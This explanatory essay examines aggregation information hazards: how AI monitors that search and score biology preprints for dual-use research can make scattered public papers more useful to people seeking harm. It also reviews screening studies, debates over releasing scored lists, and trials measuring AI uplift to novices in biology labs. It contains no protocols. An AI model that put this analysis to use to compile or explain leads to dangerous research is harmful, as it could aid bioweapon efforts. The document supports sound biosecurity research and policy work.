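# Information hazards from safety systems that collect and summarize dangerous research

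## How a collection can be more dangerous than its parts

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will let someone cause harm. Most discussion of information hazards concerns single items, such as the blueprint of a weapon or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. But people who want to prevent harm often have to gather information about many dangers first. Governments keep registers of chemical plants, virologists rank viruses by the threat they pose, and AI systems now search biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) for research that someone could misuse. Here, a safety monitor is a person, agency or AI system that gathers such information, and aggregation is the gathering of it into one list, database, map or summary.

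An aggregation hazard is harm that a collection makes possible beyond what its parts made possible while they were scattered. Governments act as if such harm can occur. US secrecy rules, for example, let officials classify a collection of unclassified items. Often, though, every item in the collection is already public, and it is hard to see what harm a list of two hundred papers' titles could add if anyone can read each paper in a library.

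### Information hazards and research of concern

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may do harm itself or enable someone to do harm. The word "true" excludes lies and mistakes, and "potential" means that a file can be a hazard before anyone leaks it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND by Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, adopts the definition almost word for word. *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), a summary of a book in a NATO science series, describes a chapter that counts the spread of computational models, as well as biological data, as a possible hazard.

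Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a virus sequence or a blueprint. An idea hazard can arise without specifics. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible also helps. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already "known".

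Attention hazards are the type of information hazard most relevant to lists. Someone who wants to do harm must choose among countless methods, which Bostrom calls "a vast search task", and anyone who narrows the options does part of that search for them. He adds that the better defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an opponent. Clumsy concealment can also draw attention to what is being hidden. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

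Bostrom's paper provides terms for the possible harms of information, but he expressly declines to estimate how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results people could use for good or harm, which describes a great deal of science. Biologists and their funders call the small, worrying part of it dual-use research of concern (DURC). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines DURC as life-science research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The misuse must also pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably" means that relevant experts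 would give the outcome a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy. It uses the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and does not define DURC. Gain of function is any change that gives an organism or gene a new or stronger property, and only a small part of such research is dangerous. Under the new policy, the research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy explicitly defines to include an information hazard. US policy had used the term DURC since 2012, so the disputes of those years center on it.

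Both policies assess research one project at a time, and they largely do not cover a monitor's list of papers because compiling one does not involve handling a biological agent. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but it directs the White House science office to convene a group to track developments where biology and AI meet.

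### Four things a collection can add

The most obvious way a collection helps its reader is by saving time, even when it contains nothing secret. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in a standard medical indexing vocabulary. Checking whether anyone had studied each substance for its effect on each disease would take over 300 million searches. Swanson tried a small, mostly random sample of 18 substances and 47 diseases, and 789 of the 846 pairs returned no papers. A list of the other 57 pairs would spare the next person those 789 empty searches.

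A collection can also single out the papers that matter, which helps a reader who has the right paper but doesn't know it is worth reading. In a 1988 review, Swanson discussed three papers that connected magnesium with migraine. Before then, the three papers had been cited twice in total. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited them, and all but two of those articles also cited his review.

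Swanson's review did more than point readers to the old papers, which makes the case a little less clear. It also laid out eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine, and Swanson suspected that this explanation was what got people's attention. Interest in magnesium might also have grown without him. But the overlap in citations is close to what we would expect if most later readers found the old papers through his review.

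A collection can also reveal facts about the set as a whole. Suppose every bakery in a town posts its opening hours on its own door. If someone copies all the hours into one table, readers can see that no bakery opens on Monday, which no single door shows. This conclusion depends on the table being complete, because a missing bakery might open on Monday. Completeness is therefore useful in itself, since a person with the full list knows when to stop looking and what the gaps mean. In a partial list, a gap might only be something the compiler overlooked.

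The remaining effect is inference, where a reader puts items together and learns something about the world that none of them states. The border with patterns is not sharp, but the best-known example falls well on this side of it. In 1986 Swanson published "Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge". Raynaud's syndrome is a circulatory disorder that restricts blood flow to the extremities. Swanson was not a physician and ran no experiment. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for biomedical discovery, retraces what he did:

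- He searched the papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells.
- He searched papers on those properties of blood, leaving out any whose title mentioned Raynaud's.
- There he found that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

Two groups of researchers had each published half of the evidence that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but they did not cite one another, so nobody had drawn the conclusion. Tanja Bekhuis describes the general pattern in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (2006): one body of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and no paper links A to C. Aggregation matters because only someone who has both bodies of papers in view can see the link.

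Swanson's inference was still a hypothesis at that point. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long they could bear cold before an attack began. The fish-oil group's median rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The researchers concluded that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. In this small trial, the inference held for only some patients, and finding that out took volunteers, equipment and 17 weeks.

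The literature is also not so full of such finds that collecting papers is enough to reveal them. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004), Jonathan Wren processed 12.9 million records from the medical literature and found 10.9 million direct links among 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other objects. A few of these objects are so common that they connect to nearly everything ("blood" appears in 17.5% of the records). As a result, almost any starting point leads to most of the network through one intermediate step. Indirect links are therefore very abundant, and nearly all the difficulty lies in telling which of them mean anything.

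For a long time, there were also few confirmed successes. Bekhuis reported that developers commonly tested their discovery software by checking whether it could rediscover Swanson's early results, because the field had hardly any other agreed standard. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026) still cites Swanson's 1986 paper alongside current AI systems for generating research ideas.

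### How an AI monitor works

An AI monitor for scientific papers works much like the tools researchers use to find medical studies, except that its criteria concern misuse rather than patients and treatments. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis surveyed 34 papers on such tools in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026). Typically, a language model turns a request in plain English into database queries. The system collects the results, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how well they fit the request, sometimes also using citation counts. A model then compares each title and abstract with written criteria and gives a verdict or a score. In one tool for medical literature, a separate component repeats the search if too few papers pass. Finally, a model may write a summary, ranging from one line per paper to an overview of the field.

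Each step in collecting and summarizing dangerous research can add to the danger in a different way. The search saves time, the scores point to what matters, and the assembled set may show a pattern. The summary is the most sensitive, because a model's explanation of why several papers are worrying together may include the inference that a reader would otherwise have had to make alone.

It is often unclear how well these searches work. Of the 14 papers that Adamidi and colleagues class as core literature search, four report no formal quantitative evaluation of the search itself. Without one, a monitor's operator cannot tell what share of the relevant papers the monitor has missed. That is bad for safety, and it also means that such a list cannot be assumed to be complete.

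### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a corpus holds 50,000 papers, 50 of which are relevant, and a monitor flags 200 papers, including 40 of the relevant ones. Relevant papers make up 0.1% of the corpus and 20% of the flagged list. Someone who reads 100 papers a day would need 500 days to read the corpus and two days to read the list.

The comparison slightly overstates the time the monitor's list saves, because 500 days of reading would turn up all 50 papers and the list has only 40. Someone reading the corpus in random order would need about 390 days, on average, to find 40. The difference is still very large. The same reader would reach the first relevant paper after about 980 others, or ten days' work, while on the list it would be about the fifth paper.

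The list in this example also contains 160 false alarms, so its reader needs enough judgment to tell them from the 40 relevant papers. The monitor missed another ten relevant papers, about one in 5,000 of the 49,800 it did not flag, so anyone who treats the unflagged papers as harmless will be wrong about those ten.

This arithmetic covers only the time it takes to find the 40 papers. Using them may also take training, equipment, materials, money and many failed attempts. If that work would take a competent team another five years, the list cuts the whole project from about 2,325 days to 1,827, a reduction of about a fifth, even though the search itself is 250 times faster. The saving is nearly as large as it first appeared if the search was the main obstacle, but the list doesn't help someone who could never manage the later steps.

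Atanda and colleagues at RAND recount how Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, began an anthrax program in 2001 after studying open Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale release it intended. The researchers present the case as a warning about unrestricted publication, which is reasonable, since the reading gave the group both a motive and a direction. But the group also failed despite having the papers, and one failed program cannot establish how much the literature contributed.

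### Comparing a collection with what readers already have

Any collection should be compared with what a capable reader could already assemble. The 500 days in the example are also the wrong baseline, because hardly anyone reads a corpus from end to end. A graduate student with an ordinary search engine might narrow the 50,000 papers to 2,000 and keep 45 of the 50 that matter. Reading those 2,000 would take 20 days. The monitor would save that student 18 days but find five fewer relevant papers. If a published review already discusses 35 of the monitor's 40, the list adds little beyond the other five. But if the dangerous papers share no obvious vocabulary and the student's search misses most of them, the baseline rises back toward 500 days and the monitor contributes a lot.

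Ordinary search tools can narrow a large literature considerably. For their survey, Adamidi and colleagues searched an index of more than 250 million publications with one query, a string of phrases joined by AND and OR. The query narrowed the index to 1,589 candidates before any expert read a paper. The three researchers checked these against their criteria and kept 34, about 2%. This case is harmless, and it is easy because papers about language models tend to say so in the title. But it shows that a monitor's list can be worth much less than it appears when a competent person could have typed the query.

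A monitor's bare list of titles may add little for a specialist who knows the field, while a sentence on why each paper is worrying adds more. In the framework from Atanda and colleagues, researchers first consider whether their project would uncover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify existing hazards. A collection of public papers falls under the last of these. Later questions cover novelty and accessibility, and the answers inform scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence. Atanda and colleagues warn that such a scale can give probabilities of 0.01% and 1% the same score, a hundredfold difference that may be decisive when assessing rare disasters.

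Deciding who the capable reader is poses a harder problem. An expert could probably have assembled the list, so it mainly saves them time. A novice, who could not have assembled it, gains far more information but is least able to act on it. The worrying reader is probably somewhere in between, skilled enough to use a result but without enough knowledge of the field to have found it. The number of such people is hard to estimate.

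The baseline also changes over time. A list that would have taken a specialist months to compile in 2011 may take an afternoon with the search tools of 2026. As those tools improve, the same list adds less to what its readers could do without it, even though the scattered papers themselves become more dangerous.

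## AI systems that search biology papers for dangerous research

Since 2023, three research teams have used software to search biology papers for gain-of-function or dual-use research. One found about 7,000 papers, another 232 and the third 15. The totals measure different things because the teams searched different collections and asked different questions. One team published statistics and a few examples, while the other two released results for individual papers.

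### How the teams narrowed the literature

The largest total came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) wanted to show US policymakers how much ordinary science a restriction on gain-of-function research might affect. They therefore also counted loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen, because scientists do both with the same methods and often in the same study.

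They started with PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical citations. Using its subject tags and other metadata, they kept experimental papers published since 2000 that involved both animals and a virus, infection or other pathogen. That left 159,227 candidates. CSET's experts then defined relevant research as any study that raised or lowered a pathogen's growth, severity, spread, or resistance to immunity or drugs. They wrote 201 rules, each using a feature of a text as weak evidence for or against a match. The rules put rough labels on more than 900,000 documents, and a neural network trained on those labels identified about 7,000 relevant papers.

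Most of these papers are not dangerous in any ordinary sense. In a sample of 488, the experts found nearly twice as many studies that weakened a pathogen as strengthened one. About a quarter were directly about vaccines, and fewer than 1% used pathogens that require the highest level of laboratory containment.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to research of concern. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a large preprint server for biology. They first used a simple text filter to match the abstracts against terms from US policy and from a control list of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The filter passed 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model,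 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these, leaving the other 1,361 unscored.

GPT-4.1 scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine follow the US definition of DURC, and three follow the US definition of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to measure how much practical detail an abstract reveals. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers averaged the results and flagged any preprint whose average reached 3 on at least one criterion. They flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints: 114 on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on practical detail. Only 13 reached the threshold in all three groups.

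This rule is broad. A preprint can score 3 because of what its type of experiment implies, even if the abstract reports no worrying result. One of the pandemic criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could spread widely among people, which is also true of much vaccine research. Sharma and colleagues call the content they found "dual-use-adjacent", and they explicitly do not argue that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that anyone was negligent in posting them.

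In May 2025, an executive order barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defined partly by seven experimental outcomes taken from the 2012 DURC policy. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), who work at RAND and two research contractors, asked how much of the research that scientists call "gain of function" meets those criteria.

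Researchers found 20,099 PubMed papers with the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Using word lists, they determined that about 73% concerned human genes, in fields such as cancer research and neurology, and mentioned no microbe. People then reviewed the remaining 5,346, with help from software that extracted the names of organisms and diseases, and judged that 145 appeared to concern dangerous gain of function. Of these, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers, and 86 reported experiments. In the end, 15 papers met the criteria, fewer than one in a thousand of those found.

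Of the 86 experimental papers, 47 concerned drug resistance. None of these is among the 15, although making a pathogen resistant to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Most of the 47 traced resistance that already existed in natural samples, but in five, researchers had produced the resistance themselves. Counting those five would raise the total from 15 to as many as 20.

### False alarms and missed papers

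A search's precision is the share of its flagged papers that belong on the list. Its recall is the share of all papers belonging on the list that the search flagged. Of the three teams, only CSET measured both. Its experts checked samples of 200 and 1,000 documents and estimated a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.80.

At these error rates, if the classifier picked out 7,000 papers, about 4,060 of them fit CSET's definition and 2,940 are false alarms. The classifier would also have missed about 1,015 papers that fit, so the true total would be about 5,100. Schuerger and colleagues use 7,000 both for the number of papers the classifier surfaced and for their estimate of how many meet the definition, but it is hard to see how it can be both with these error rates.

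Sharma and colleagues did not measure precision or recall, because no experts have checked the scores on a large scale. They plan to compare the scores with expert judgments later. They also scored two control sets that should contain almost nothing of concern. One was 500 random bioRxiv preprints that had not passed the text filter, and the other was 500 random papers from arXiv, a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The bioRxiv set averaged 0.020 out of 5, and the arXiv set averaged 0.001.

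So the model does not rate every paper as dangerous, but these are easy cases. A harder test would use harmless papers about the same pathogens, which a model is likely to confuse with research of concern. The researchers also had no positive control, meaning a set of papers that experts already regard as dual-use research of concern, so nobody can tell how many such papers the model would miss. Their statistical test compares the scores with random scoring, which would average 2.5, and almost any working model would pass it.

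The first control set also doesn't rule out a large number of missed papers, despite its low average. Even if none of the 500 preprints reached the threshold for a flag, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate among preprints outside the filter at up to 3 in 500, or 0.6%. The filter excluded 50,352 preprints, so about 300 of them could have reached the threshold, which is more than the 232 that the whole system flagged.

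Godbold and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how much a keyword search can miss. Since 2005, they have collected genetic sequences that help microbes cause disease, for use in screening orders of synthetic DNA. In that work they found 62 papers in which researchers moved such a sequence into a different microbe and showed that the microbe gained a pathogenic function. Only 12 of the 62 use the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so searching titles and abstracts for the phrase would have missed the other 50. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia researcher who has worked with the team for over 15 years, concludes that keyword screening would miss most of the research that oversight is meant to catch.

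That conclusion is probably right for this phrase, but the 62 papers are not a random sample. They came from one team's collection, and a few show only that a microbe became better at sticking to cells, which Godbold and colleagues do not count as dangerous. The filter in the bioRxiv study also did not depend on the phrase, since it included the names of pathogens. But that may not solve the problem, because none of the viruses or bacterial sequences in Godbold's 15 papers came from the US government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins it controls most tightly. A filter that relies heavily on official lists could miss such research.

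### Agreement between runs and between experts

Although Sharma and colleagues could not measure how often the model was right, they did measure how consistent it was. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among several sets of scores with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The version for ranked scores gives more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 2 and 3. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

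Alpha can be low even when two runs agree about nearly every paper. Suppose each run flags 30 papers out of 1,000, with only ten in common. The runs disagree on 40 papers, so they agree on 96% of the collection. But two runs that each flagged 3% of the papers at random would disagree on only 5.8% of them. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/5.8, or about 0.31. A low value is appropriate if the purpose is to make a list, because two thirds of the papers on either list would be missing from the other.

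For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Eight criteria reached 0.67, counting one at 0.668. The two lowest values were for criteria that the researchers had devised themselves to capture practical detail. For a second OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, alpha ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Sharma and colleagues report that ten criteria passed 0.67 for this model, but only five of the values they list do. Several DURC criteria also have different names in the reliability results than in the scoring instructions, so it isn't clear which value belongs to which criterion.

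Small differences between runs matter because the flag depends on a fixed threshold. A preprint that scores 3 on a criterion in all three runs gets a flag, but if one run scores it 2, the average falls to 2.67 and it does not. Few preprints scored much above 3, so many of the 232 are probably close to the threshold. Each preprint is scored on 17 criteria, so it has 17 chances to cross the threshold.

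A high alpha also doesn't show that a model's scores are accurate, since a model that makes the same mistake three times gets a perfect alpha. On the same 1,000 preprints, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 and gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19, a sixfold difference that alpha doesn't measure because it is calculated separately for each model. Part of this gap may be an error, because nearly all of GPT-4.1's scores fall below 1 on the researchers' own chart, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.16. GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025, and a newer model might be more consistent and more accurate.

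Human experts, the obvious standard for checking a model, also disagree with one another. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefense or virology, to judge 22 virus studies. The specialists agreed that nine were dangerous gain-of-function research and six were not, but split on the other seven. The number of dangerous studies is therefore nine if all three must agree, 13 by majority vote and 16 if one vote is enough.

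The three specialists' votes give an alpha of about 0.57, in the middle of the range for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because there were only 22 studies, and the team chose them to show how hard these judgments can be. On the other hand, the most experienced specialist wrote an assessment first and the other two then said whether they agreed, which would tend to make the votes more alike. One paper also appears twice among the 22, with a unanimous vote in one place and a split vote in the other. This may be a clerical error, in which case there were only 21 papers.

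| Who judged | What they judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Experts working with Schuerger and colleagues | Whether 50 documents fit the definition of gain- or loss-of-function research | 0.85 |
| Specialists working with Godbold and colleagues | Whether 22 virus studies were dangerous gain of function | about 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1, in three runs by Sharma and colleagues | 1,000 preprints on 17 criteria | 0.33 to 0.80 |
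| gpt-oss-120b, in three runs by Sharma and colleagues | The same preprints and criteria | 0.25 to 0.84 |

CSET's experts had the easier question of whether a study changed what a pathogen can do. That is mostly a matter of fact, and a careful reader can find the answer in the paper. Deciding whether the change was dangerous requires a view about what the researchers should have expected. In one of the split cases, the first specialist noted that the experiment had not produced the worrying trait but thought the researchers had expected it to. The other specialists could reasonably weigh that differently. Officials face the same difficulty with every proposal, because they have to judge it before anyone knows the result.

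Newer rules may not help much. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the July 2026 policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies it covers. If experts cannot agree on which papers belong on a list, evaluators must choose whose judgment to use before they can calculate a model's precision.

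### What each team released

CSET released the least. Schuerger and colleagues published percentages, charts and short descriptions of a few studies, such as one that weakened an animal virus to make a vaccine. They did not publish the list of about 7,000 papers or say why they left it out. CSET's web page for the report has a summary but no dataset. Policy reports often leave out their underlying data, so the omission does not show that CSET made a decision about information hazards.

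CSET's researchers withheld the list but still used their findings. In an essay for Think Global Health, they argued against uniform restrictions on gain-of-function research because most of the studies they had found avoid both the highest-risk pathogens and the animals most likely to infect people. Readers can follow this argument from the proportions alone, without the papers' titles. They have to take those proportions on trust, but CSET's published error rates give them some idea of how accurate the figures are.

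Godbold and colleagues released much more. They cite the 15 papers individually, discuss many of the 62, and provide a table of the sequences with a brief summary of each result. They also published their word lists and code. They say they want to help researchers and officials recognize dangerous gain of function, and worked examples do help with that. Their limitations section discusses papers they may have missed, but not whether the collection could help someone cause harm.

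Sharma and colleagues wrote that they were releasing their prompts, scoring rubrics and annotated dataset "to enable independent verification and iterative improvement". In their impact statement, they acknowledge that others could misuse the tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, but they don't mention that someone might use the scored list as a guide to dangerous papers. The omission is surprising because their study is about how public information could be misused, and it leaves readers to work out how much the release adds to the risk.

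### What the scored preprints add for a reader

Most of the reduction from 52,713 preprints to 232 came from the text filter, which drew on official lists that anyone can consult. To estimate the time that GPT-4.1's scores save, it is fairer to compare the 1,000 preprints it scored with the 232 it flagged. At the earlier example's pace of 100 papers a day, someone would need ten days to go through the first group and a little over two for the second. The scores save that reader about eight days, and fewer if the reader has their own language model.

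The scores draw more attention to particular papers than a plain list of 232 titles would. Readers could use the scores on 17 criteria to sort the papers by the type of concern and its apparent strength, starting with the 13 preprints that reached the threshold in all three groups. GPT-4.1 also wrote a line or two of evidence for each score above zero. If the released annotations include those notes, they explain the concerns to readers who could not have recognized the papers alone. Bostrom described this kind of risk as an attention hazard, and it is the most serious objection to the release.

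How serious this hazard is depends on how accurate the scores are. A high score means that one language model rated an abstract as similar to research of concern. The research may still be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm, and Sharma and colleagues note that their scores don't account for the technical, regulatory and safety barriers to misuse.

The collection is too incomplete for readers to learn much from it as a whole. It includes only the 1,000 most recent preprints that passed the filter, all from one server, two years and one language. The paper's charts already show the broad patterns, such as which types of concern are most common.

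GPT-4.1 also judged each preprint on its own and did not look for connections between them, so the dataset contains nothing like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. A reader who wanted such links would have to search the flagged preprints for them or have an AI system do it.

### The dispute over releasing scored lists

The best argument for release is that outsiders have good reason to check this work. Readers can see the miscount of reliable criteria and the mismatched names in the paper itself, but nobody can explain the odd average score without the underlying data. To measure precision, experts also have to see which preprints the model flagged and judge whether it was right. If governments or preprint servers rely on such scores, someone outside the team should check them first.

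The prompts and rubrics alone would not allow an exact check. Anyone could use them to score the same public abstracts again, but the low alphas mean that a new run would probably produce a somewhat different list. Even so, withholding the list while publishing the method would protect very little, because anyone could repeat the scoring.

The screening can be verified without publishing the list of flagged preprints to everyone. A dozen experts with access to the 232 flagged preprints and a random sample of the rest could estimate both error rates and publish their estimates. CSET's own experts did roughly this with their samples, though they were checking their own team's work. Sharma and colleagues also propose that biosafety committees at research institutions use screening tools to decide which submissions need expert review first. This use doesn't require a public list either, because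 the committees need a tool that works on new submissions, and a list of old preprints would be of little help.

Sharma and colleagues also want AI developers to use the flags to keep hazardous papers out of the training data of scientific models. This is a better argument for sharing the list, since developers can't remove papers they haven't identified. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a collective process for deciding which types of biological data are sensitive, so that developers don't each have to decide alone. But so few developers build large models that a team could send them a list privately. A rough list may also be enough for this purpose, because a developer who removes some harmless papers by mistake loses only a little useful training data.

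Defenders of release can also point out that every abstract on the list was already public and that the scores contain many errors. The first point is true but leaves open the main question, which is whether collecting public items can make them more dangerous. As for the second, a list with many errors can be useless for regulation but still somewhat useful for misuse. A preprint server that wanted to restrict access to papers would need to be right about nearly all of them to avoid obstructing legitimate science. Someone looking for a dangerous idea needs only a few good leads and can discard the false alarms by reading the abstracts.

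The errors can also harm scientists. A public dataset attaches dual-use scores to identifiable preprints, and nobody knows how many of the 232 flags an expert would uphold. Based on a CSET survey of researchers that drew only 14 responses, Schuerger and colleagues suspect that scientists avoid speaking publicly about gain-of-function research for fear of losing funding and support. An unvalidated flag could add to that fear, which is close to the misuse that Sharma and colleagues did anticipate.

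The release is also in tension with the study's own reasoning. Sharma and colleagues describe three steps: preprints contain technical detail, language models can explain that detail to people with little expertise, and those people may then attempt experiments that were previously beyond them. They say that their study tests only the first step. If the other two hold, a scored list of the preprints with the most worrying detail would be a convenient starting point for such a person. If they don't, the list is fairly harmless, and so is much of the material that the screening is meant to find. The researchers also suggest that journals restrict detailed methods to authenticated readers, but they did not restrict their own dataset in this way.

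Other teams have been more cautious. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 107 tests of how AI agents handle biosecurity tasks. Its developers published two paired examples and keep the full set under restricted access, which they describe as accepted practice in biosecurity research. *BioTIER* (2026), which has 542 questions for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous requests, sorts its material into risk tiers and recommends different access for each. Neither is an exact parallel, because experts wrote new material for both, while the bioRxiv abstracts were already public. Restricting the new material therefore prevents more than restricting an index to those abstracts would.

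The dataset in its current form probably adds little danger. It saves a capable reader about a week, its rankings are unreliable, and it covers a small part of the literature. The benefit of making it public is also modest, since a few outside experts could do the most important checks. A reasonable person could have decided either way, but the decision should have come with at least a paragraph of explanation.

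Releasing the next version of the dataset would be harder to defend. Sharma and colleagues plan to extend the screening to full texts, supplements, code and figures to "capture granular protocols". They also intend to calibrate the scores against expert judgments, replace the text filter with one that recognizes paraphrases, and add other servers and languages. These changes make sense for a safety monitor, but they would make the list more accurate, more complete and much more detailed, so most of the reasons for thinking the present dataset is safe to release would no longer apply. A mistaken release would also be permanent. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which reported on a proposal by more than 100 researchers to restrict certain biological data, noted that nobody can recall such information once it reaches the open web.

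## What AI adds when it gathers scattered knowledge

The danger of a digest of public papers depends on what its readers can do with it. Researchers who test AI models for this kind of danger measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. In the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory, researchers found little, but the trial was too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

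### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025.

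The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests turned off. The internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, preprint servers and YouTube, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help.

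This comparison comes close to directly testing aggregation for one kind of reader, because both groups could reach the same public pages but only one had a system that would gather and explain them.

The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants worked with a harmless virus that gene therapists use as a carrier. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

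| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, those with full attendance records | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the gap is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. For this task, the P value across all participants was 0.059, meaning chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time. It was 0.025 among those who attended at least 35 sessions, which excludes everyone who dropped out. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from AI. These results are suggestive but not strong evidence.

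Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. So the models seem to have helped people start and keep going, even though they didn't help more people finish.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones about equally often. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

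### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people finished the core tasks, which left little to compare. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From a base of 6.6%, that would raise the success rate to about 12%. The trial therefore had an almost two in three chance of missing the effect if AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who finished.

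The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to an improvement of about two and a half times. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Even so, its upper limit makes a tenfold improvement unlikely for these novices with these models.

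The trial doesn't settle the matter for late 2026, mainly because it used older models. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Companies have released several generations of models since then. The worst failures in the DNA task were errors of analysis, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer of them.

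People have also had more practice with AI than the participants, who had four hours of training. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. The researchers advise against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

In other ways, the trial was easier than reality. The researchers had simplified some tasks, and participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy anything or join the steps into one continuous project. Someone working outside the trial would face those obstacles even with a better model.

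### Tests on paper and tests with experts

Researchers have found much larger effects on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On average, though, they scored lower than the AI models did alone.

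This result may differ from that of the laboratory trial because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. But the novices in the two studies also used different models on different tasks. A newer model might have narrowed the gap, but nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with one.

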